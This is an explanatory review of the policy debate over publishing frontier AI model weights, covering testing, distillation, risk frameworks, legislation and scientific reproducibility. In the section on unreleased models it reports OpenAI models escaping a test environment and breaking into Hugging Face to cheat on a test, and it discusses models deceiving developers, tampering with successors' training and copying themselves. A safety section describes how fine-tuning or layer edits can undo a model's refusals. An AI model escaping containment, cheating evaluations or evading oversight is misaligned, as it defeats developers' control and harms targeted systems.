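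Hardly anyone openly argues that developers should never publish frontier models. Alexander looked for the leader of that side and concluded that "Nobody's admitted to it." He found that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral, while a few supported policies that would rule out open models as a side effect. Some Trump administration officials dislike open models because the best ones are Chinese, but they haven't asked for a full ban either.

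The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a March 2026 explainer for policymakers by biosecurity specialists, describes open-weight models as "unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good". If that is right, a developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes the weights.

### Whether mandatory testing is a ban by another name

Many developers do not believe Amodei when he says he opposes a ban. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) argues that compulsory testing would amount to one. The statement leaves the tests vague, and Iaso expects officials to decide which models may be released, so that only big companies could make progress. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite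 safety regulation.

The exemption for less capable models answers much of Iaso's complaint. Iaso uses a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise chat messages, which is not the kind of model Amodei wants to test. The complaint is harder to answer for the most capable models. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its developer filters requests and bans abusers. If testers assume that users will strip the safeguards from published weights, an open-weight model with the same ability would fail, even though both developers faced the same rule.

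Much therefore depends on the pass mark, which nobody has set. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that in late July the United States had no detailed safety standards even for American models. Critics who expect a ban and supporters who deny it are both guessing, because the test does not yet exist.

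### Whether rivals will publish anyway

A developer that keeps its weights cannot stop others from publishing an equally capable model. Brockman's own account supports this objection, since open-weight models followed OpenAI's restricted ones within months. An American testing law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it would be a victim too. Uren likewise doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

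Amodei also wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that such controls can work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

Defenders of controlled access can reply that even a short delay is useful. It helps against hacking, because a few months allow companies to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. But if defences against biological threats take years to prepare, as Amodei says, a lead of four months achieves little, and the case for withholding models depends on developers in other countries doing the same.

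The objection is also weaker for the first developer to reach a new ability. No rival yet has an equivalent model to publish, so withholding the weights keeps the ability out of general circulation. This benefit shrinks as others catch up, and eventually anyone can download an equivalent model elsewhere.

### Theft and distillation

Closed weights may also be stolen. Brockman describes how a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems in July 2026, which suggests that even a leading developer can have serious gaps in its defences. The risk of theft makes control less reliable, but it does not make a closed model equivalent to a published one. Publication gives everyone the model at once, whereas theft may never happen, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself.

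Through distillation, a company can train its own model on a closed model's answers without breaking into the developer's systems. Amodei says this takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. If he is right, a developer that sells access to a closed model also passes on some of the model's abilities.

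In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation" of American models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were possible, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Axios reported that supporters of open models fear that punishing distillation as theft would in practice restrict open-weight models made without it.

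People who know the technology doubt that distillation explains most of Kimi K3's success. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His view deserves particular weight because OpenAI has warned against distillation. According to Uren, Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

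The case for control is stronger if distillation accounts for much of the progress in open models, because closed developers could then slow that progress by detecting bulk copying and keeping their most dangerous capabilities away from ordinary customers. If distillation accounts for little, rivals will reach the same capabilities through their own research, and withholding them will delay rivals less.

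### The commercial interest in closed models

Controlled access suits companies that sell access to their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, although only Anthropic refused to sign the July letter. Like Ng, Sacks and other critics suspect that safety rules would shield the largest companies from competitors, an outcome known as regulatory capture.

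Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal. But his proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's position on testing fits his claim better. It backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months, with financial penalties for companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI backed a weaker version. Anthropic would have had to pay those costs too, although a large company can absorb them more easily than a small one.

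Some arguments against open models are about money. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's claim that free models will destroy the investment needed to build the most advanced ones. Customers who still need the best models will keep paying for them, and those who switch have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price. Lost revenue for closed developers may be a reason to worry about research funding, but it does not make a published model dangerous.

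### The danger from unreleased models

The models that leading companies keep to themselves may be a more urgent danger than open-weight ones. danielms (2026) made this argument in November in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. He thinks the biggest problem is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. Leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones in AI research, and only those companies have enough computing power to use this ability fully. He would therefore stop frontier development, which does not require banning open models. He discloses at the start that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

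Other evidence supports his concern about internal models. OpenAI's own models, including one it had not released, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and Uren describes how they escaped from the test environment and broke in to cheat on the test. Brockman later admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless intend to hand most of their research to AI, which will necessarily leave less room for human oversight.

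Keeping a model inside the company also concentrates power. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who objected in June that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. Howard wants AI research to be as open as possible, but he argues that anyone who wants to slow it down should first bar their own company from using its best model for that research.

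Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) replies that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitoring cannot catch a user making a weapon, Patel does not trust it to catch AI agents tampering with the next model's training.

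Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the public to have had access to the model for at least 90 days. He has in mind a hosted service with safeguards, so his plan would not require anyone to publish weights. He fears that without such a rule the gap between internal and public models will grow, because preparing a model for release takes effort that a company could put into building the next one.

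Patel's reasoning is convincing when the danger comes from the model itself, since a model that deceives its developer is most dangerous where it can influence its successors. It is less convincing for dangers that come from users, because a company might reasonably let a few hundred vetted employees use a model that can explain how to make a pathogen while withholding it from millions of strangers.

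Criminals can misuse a published model regardless of what OpenAI keeps on its own machines, so the risks of internal models don't make open ones any safer. They do weaken the assumption that closed models are under control. Outsiders can test a hosted model and report its faults, but they cannot examine one that never leaves the company. Internal models also call for caution about permanent mistakes, because if one copied itself to other computers, recalling it might be as hard for the developer as recalling a published model.

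## The case for deciding release by release

Some researchers would judge each model separately rather than default to open or closed release. They would weigh the added danger against the added benefit, compared with what is already available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, supports openness "where risks can be responsibly managed" and recommends public investment in the ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse.

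People on both sides of the dispute accept parts of this view. AI Frontiers would restrict only models with unacceptable risks, and Amodei wants each capable model tested before release. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publication may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, though this depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

### The marginal-risk method

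The best-known way of estimating the added danger comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to stop it. It has six steps, which scam emails can illustrate:

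1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would do what, how, and with what resources. "Cybercrime" is too vague, but "a lone fraudster sends personalised scam emails to a company's staff" is specific enough.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Fraudsters wrote such emails long before anyone published a language model.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Email providers filter spam, operating systems warn about suspicious files, and the law punishes fraud.
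4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Find out whether the model lets the fraudster do something new or get past those defences. A filter that catches scam emails may work equally well whoever wrote them.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk.** Defenders can adapt their tools, and may use the same model to do so.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions**, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

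The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. A model may add a great deal of risk compared with a web search, but compared with the same model on a hosted service, it adds only the risk that the service would have prevented. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

They considered two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the automated search for software flaws. They judged the added risk to be low because attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems.

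The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping tools had existed for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, other people could use it without any skill. Many of these models could run on a phone. The paper reports clear harm in real incidents and few workable defences, and therefore concludes that the added risk was considerable. Developers could not withdraw the models in either case, which suggests that permanence alone does not determine whether a release is dangerous.

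The February 2024 assessment of software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look weaker after Anthropic restricted Mythos and the surge of critical flaws in October 2026. Because the assumptions were stated openly, readers can see which parts of the analysis need redoing.

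When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their method is not enough for deciding on a release. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

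### A worked example

Suppose criminals make 500 attempts a year to break into hospital computers for ransom. With existing tools, 1% succeed, resulting in five break-ins. Testers estimate that with a new model 1.2% would succeed, resulting in six. (These numbers are invented.) The release would therefore add one break-in a year. Blaming the model for all six would greatly exaggerate its effect, but dismissing the risk because criminals could already break into hospitals would ignore the additional break-in.

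Suppose that each break-in costs $10 million. The release is then worthwhile if it brings more than $10 million a year in benefits. Those benefits must also be marginal, so if companies can already download a model that is nearly as good, the new one should get credit only for the improvement. Supporters of openness sometimes cite the value of open models as a whole, which is little help in estimating the value of one more.

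The success rate is also only part of the danger. If the model makes break-ins so easy that attempts double to 1,000, a 1.2% success rate produces 12 break-ins. Each break-in might also do more damage. Averages are especially unhelpful for biological weapons, where a single success could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The difference between 1.0% and 1.2% is also very hard to measure. In a trial with 500 attempts in each group, it amounts to one extra success, which chance alone could easily produce. A trial would need roughly 43,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Evaluators therefore measure something easier, such as how many steps of an attack a model can complete, and infer the effect on real attacks. A small rise in real harm could be important and still go undetected in any practical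 test.

### How small increases add up

Suppose developers publish ten such models in succession. Each adds 0.2 percentage points to the success rate, and reviewers compare each model with the one before.

| Models published | Success rate | Successes in 500 attempts | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.2% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
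| 10 | 3.0% | 15 | 1 | 10 |

Each reviewer correctly finds that one model adds one success, but together the ten models triple the total. Reviewers who look at percentage increases may even find the later releases more reassuring, because the first model raises the number of successes by 20% and the tenth, starting from a higher baseline, raises it by only 7%. If each model instead raised the success rate by a fifth, the tenth would bring it to about 6.2%.

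Bengio and colleagues object to judging releases by marginal risk, warning that small increases in risk can add up to a much larger danger even if each release seems acceptable by itself.

The problem comes from moving the baseline with every release, which the method doesn't require. Reviewers could compare every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, or set a ceiling for the total. With a ceiling of 2.0%, the fifth model in the example would reach it and the sixth would fail. The sixth model's developer might reasonably complain, since the model adds no more danger than the first did.

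A ceiling also needs somebody to enforce it across all developers. A company that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model next month can truthfully say its own release adds only a month of risk. If every company reasons this way, they all publish. Shared rules would help. CFG wants standards that set clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and more resilient societies.

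The total need not keep rising, because defences can improve between releases. If hospitals fixed enough flaws after each release to cut the success rate by 0.2 points, the rate would never go above 1.2%. Whether defences can keep up depends on how quickly defenders work and how often new models appear. Accumulation is therefore a more serious objection in biology than in hacking, because biological defences take longer to build.

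### When the evidence is unclear

Reviewers can also disagree because they imagine different attackers. A model might be no help to a government laboratory but a great help to a student with some training and no supervisor. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to medical trials, in which researchers declare their analysis in advance so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results. His proposal would make the first of the six steps more precise and allow outsiders to compare different developers' tests.

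Even with better descriptions, testing would still have a basic limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive testing had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

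A careful review of the most capable models may therefore end without a clear answer. The decision-maker must then default either to publishing the model because nobody has shown it to be dangerous or to withholding it because nobody has shown it to be safe. Judging each release separately settles many easy cases, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over open and closed release for the models that people argue about most. It is also unclear who would act on a bad result. According to Zhang, government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for using it.

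### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

A detailed attempt to turn the approach into a procedure came in November 2026 from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. It does not cover the loss of human control over AI, because the authors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. They assess misuse and accidents along four dimensions:

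- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. A published model may run in a hospital or in a personal project that no regulator knows about.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm. People who might misuse a model range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so an ordinary user need not be able to do so.
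- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable once hospitals improve their security. But a published model is available in every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so a judgement based on one well-prepared country could be too optimistic.

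Concordia AI and Z.ai set a lower capability threshold for models with public weights than for closed models. A closed developer can prevent some of the harm with filters and bans, whereas publishing the weights gives the model to every kind of attacker at once. An ability that is tolerable behind a well-run service may therefore be too dangerous to publish. Concordia AI and Z.ai allow that the thresholds could rise if outside researchers prove good at finding and fixing problems.

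Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody removes the safeguards | Publish the weights and documentation, and watch for harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example in hacking or biology | Suspend the release and reassess |

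The yellow zone covers several arrangements, including access for vetted researchers and a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer cannot recall it, so hosting platforms and society at large have to respond.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simple checks. The authors also recommend new tests whenever the training data, the tools available to the model or the form of release changes materially. To deal with accumulation, they ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change in light of the overall trend. This is weaker than a ceiling because each developer still does its own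 review.

Z.ai publishes this kind of model, most recently GLM-5.3, which it released in stages. Its support for stricter thresholds is therefore more credible than the same advice from a seller of closed models. But Z.ai also benefits from rules that developers can apply to their own releases. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, which makes it easier for a company that wants to launch on schedule to judge its own model acceptable.

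According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. By the framework's logic, refusals matter less for an open model, since users can remove them. The model's abilities are therefore the more important result, and in both fields they were only a few months behind those of leading closed models. A green-zone decision would require those abilities to be tolerable even if the model refused nothing.

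### RAND's review of 37 model families

A method for weighing releases is useful only if developers gather the evidence it needs, and few appear to do so. In May 2026, the American research institute RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review which argues that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to public weights. It sets out four practices for what it calls proportional evaluation, and checks 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

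Concordia AI and Z.ai describe a kind of test that practices for closed models leave out. Testers with full access to the weights act as attackers and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks to find out how capable anyone could make it. A developer that tests only the finished model, with its safeguards working, learns little about what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, with fine-tuning, before publishing it.

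The count of 37 gives every family equal weight, whether its models are powerful or harmless, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Even so, outsiders cannot use unpublished evidence to judge a release. RAND's findings are not fully independent support for the framework, because Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review, also gave feedback on the framework.

Limited computing power may explain part of the gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model to test its limits takes a lot of computing power, and that thousands of models now exist, with more still appearing. Nobody could examine every derivative in this way. The best time for a thorough assessment is therefore before the original developer publishes the weights, and the assessment has to anticipate what other people will do with them.

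### Laws and bills

The EU AI Act treats open and closed models differently only below a certain level of risk. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Those who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for this exemption, because its licence restricts large hosting businesses.

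The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not it publishes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a company that changes a model significantly can take on a developer's duties. The EU thus relaxes its rules for less dangerous open models, but it applies the same danger threshold to open and closed models. Concordia AI and Z.ai would set a lower threshold for open ones.

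The United States has no comparable federal law. In August 2026, the Trump administration was running a voluntary and largely secret review of models before release. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American, and should include them. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, defends the exclusion. It argues that a closed developer controls a specific model and its safeguards, which reviewers can examine, whereas people will change an open-weight model after publication. That is a good reason to design a different test for open models, but a poor reason to skip testing them, because publication is permanent.

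Members of Congress put forward several AI bills in the second half of 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place. None of these accounts mentions a separate rule for open weights in any of the five bills.

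| Law or proposal | Main provision | Does it treat open and closed release differently? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Documentation for general-purpose models; tests and incident reports for the most capable | Yes for ordinary open-source models; no for those with systemic risk |
| US voluntary review, running in August 2026 | Government safety review before release | Yes, it apparently leaves out open-weight models |
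| House "kill switch" bill, July | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | No separate rule reported |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | No separate rule reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | No separate rule reported |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | No separate rule reported |
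| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions | No separate rule reported |
| Bill to promote American open models | Support for American open models; publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Yes, it favours open models, if they are American |

The same rules would affect open and closed releases differently. For example, an order under the kill-switch bill could stop a hosted model but not private copies of a published one. The MONITOR Act comes closest to deciding release by release, because officials would judge each advanced model while its developer still held the weights.

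Brookings warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours usually protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions. If one condition were a published test of what an attacker could do with the weights, the safe harbour could fit well with release-by-release decisions, and developers would have a reason to run tests that, by RAND's count, most of them skip.

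## Which scientific research needs the weights

Whether research needs a model's weights depends on what the researcher is trying to learn and on whether other people need to be able to repeat the work. A good deal of research doesn't depend on open models, though their supporters often say it does. A historian who wants a model to transcribe old letters, for example, can use a hosted service and check the results against the originals. But someone who wants to know why a model makes things up may need the weights to look inside it.

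### Three problems with closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a closed model can undermine a scientific conclusion. Most of the researchers work at American universities, and one works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models.

They call the first the versioning problem. A company can change the model behind a product name, sometimes without telling anyone, so an experiment in June may not test the same model as one in March. Their example is a 2023 test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which accuracy shifted by up to 60% between the March and June versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from always guessing "prime" to always guessing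 "not prime" would fall from full marks to zero, so the models had probably changed their default guess rather than lost a skill. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can run a better test on them.

The credit assignment problem arises because a hosted service contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, filter the answer or pass sums to a calculator. In earlier research, a model with a calculator did better at arithmetic than the same model alone. So when a closed service solves a sum, an observer can't tell whether the model itself can calculate.

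The third, the information restriction problem, is that most services return only the chosen text and leave out the probabilities a language model calculates for every possible next word. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and needs something to fill an old sweater. Leaves would work and water would not, although neither is the most obvious word. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Without them, the researcher can only ask the model which word makes more sense, and that partly tests how well it answers questions.

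Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models suit some goals and not others:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and outsiders can separate the model from the rest of the service | Yes |
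| Explain a model's behaviour from its answers | Only if the company solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations | No | Sometimes; the work may also need training data or code |

As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, no company meets the conditions in the middle rows. They want journals to treat unjustified use of a closed model as a reason to reject a paper. That seems harsh for a study that finds a very large effect on a dated version of a model, but reasonable when the whole result is a difference of a few points between two products.

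### What researchers do with weights

The table above is based on reasoning about methods. The best source of evidence on what researchers actually do is *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They searched for papers that named one of eight families of open-weight models in the title or abstract, and read the most cited ones. They kept 258 papers, from 2019 to 2024, that used the models in ways that required the weights. They also collected 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted both sets into eight uses.

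| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a model further for a task or field | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Analysing a model's internal calculations | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | Yes |
| Modification | Other changes, such as letting a model handle longer texts | 16% | Yes |
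| Continued pretraining | Adding broad knowledge, for instance of a language | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a language model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on different machines | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Putting questions to a model and studying the answers | Not counted | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. In the papers on closed models, researchers almost always just prompted the models. The exceptions were eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's own service, which Miller and colleagues had to find through a targeted search. The service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, offered only a few settings and did not show how fine-tuning changed the model internally.

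OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs after January 6, 2027.

A published model can be useful to science for years. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2, then three years old, to test a way for a model to relate each word in a text to the others faster and with less memory. More than 2,000 papers have cited the work, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method. GPT-2 was far behind the best models by 2022, but being able to modify the model mattered more for this research than how capable it was.

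The sample has limits, most of which Miller and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately left out papers in which researchers only prompted open models, so their figures cannot show what share of all research needs weights. Most of the papers are in computer science, where the aim is often to study how models work internally. American models are overrepresented, and ranking papers by citations favours popular topics. The study provides convincing evidence that weights allow more kinds of research, but much less evidence about how a chemist or an economist would fare without them.

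### Safety research

Much research on making models safe requires looking inside them or changing them. In one study from the CSET sample, researchers edited individual layers of a model, the successive stages of its calculations, and found that a small change to a single layer could undo the model's safe behaviour on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Another team used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Researchers in Singapore identified several layers critical for safety and edited them so that the models would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The edited models still did well on harmless requests.

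Other safety work doesn't need the weights. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and found that a few harmful examples were enough to weaken its refusals. Training on about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened them. The finding was useful because many people were using the model. Outsiders will find such tests harder to repeat on OpenAI's models once the fine-tuning service stops taking new jobs.

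Findings from open models may not apply to the closed models that people worry about most. Most of the open models in the sample have between 7 and 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A defence that works in a small model could fail in a much larger one. Publishing the weights of models like K3 lets outside researchers test whether it does, if they can pay for the chips.

Companies' own scientists can do all of this work on closed models because they have the weights. Safety research therefore needs access to weights, but publication is only one way to give it. Publication has the advantage that the company does not choose who checks its claims. However, it also lets attackers use the same methods as safety researchers. Anyone who can locate the layers behind a model's refusals can disable those layers as well as strengthen them.

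### What happened when OpenAI withdrew Codex

Codex was an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code. It became popular with researchers, who at one point could use it for free. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using it for a limited, unspecified time.

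The announcement came during an experiment reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), in which 120 students described programs in plain English for Codex to write. Changing the model halfway through would have seriously compromised the results. OpenAI eventually postponed the shutdown until early 2024, which saved the study, but the researchers now advise others not to use proprietary models. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reported that the shutdown of a Codex model had made an earlier paper by the same team difficult to reproduce.

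*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) included a warning that free access to Codex might not last, and was published with its code and the model's answers. Others can use the saved answers to check the analysis, but not to try a slightly different question, which is often how people discover that a result is fragile.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the one used in the original study, because if the result doesn't replicate, researchers can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ. That ambiguity is sometimes harmless, since a hospital choosing a model today has little use for the exact performance of one that no longer exists. But a scientist who suspects an error in the original study needs the original model to check it.

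Retired models are only part of the reproducibility problem. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with materials that looked complete, but only five were usable. The team could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. The other 13 failed because of problems in the shared materials, and would have failed with an open-weight model too.

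Researchers can also lose access to an open-weight model if they rely on somebody else to run it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study in which the hosting company stopped offering ten of the fifteen models within about a month, including Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The researchers withdrew one of their findings and could not recreate the fault behind it, partly because the models were no longer available. Anybody can still download Gemma and run it elsewhere. But different hardware or a compressed copy can change a model's answers, so careful researchers keep the files and record the machine and software they used.

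### How far the problem extends in medicine and psychology

Medical research relies heavily on closed models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the abstracts of medical papers for the names of other language models. Of the 8,931 uses they found in 5,242 papers, 77.7% involved commercial closed models and 12.2% involved open-weight ones.

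In about 42% of cases, the company had retired the model before the paper appeared or planned to within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. Peer review can take up much of the time a model is available.

The true figure is now higher. GPT-4o, the second most used model in the collection with about 1,300 papers, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates in July 2026. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. The shutdown includes the version that Wolfrath's team used to read the abstracts, so nobody will be able to repeat their study exactly after that date either.

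In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are rapidly changing psychological research and that proprietary models threaten its transparency and reproducibility. They want psychologists to favour open models and report their use of models in a standard way. A separate group has since published such a standard, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026).

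If a psychologist uses a model to rate the anger in thousands of social media posts, the model is a measuring instrument, and an unannounced update could change its ratings halfway through the study. Good reporting would help readers spot this risk, but they would need the weights to rerun the ratings after the company retires the model.

Researchers in general are moving towards open-weight models, though perhaps not for these reasons. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of those that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Recent growth came from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

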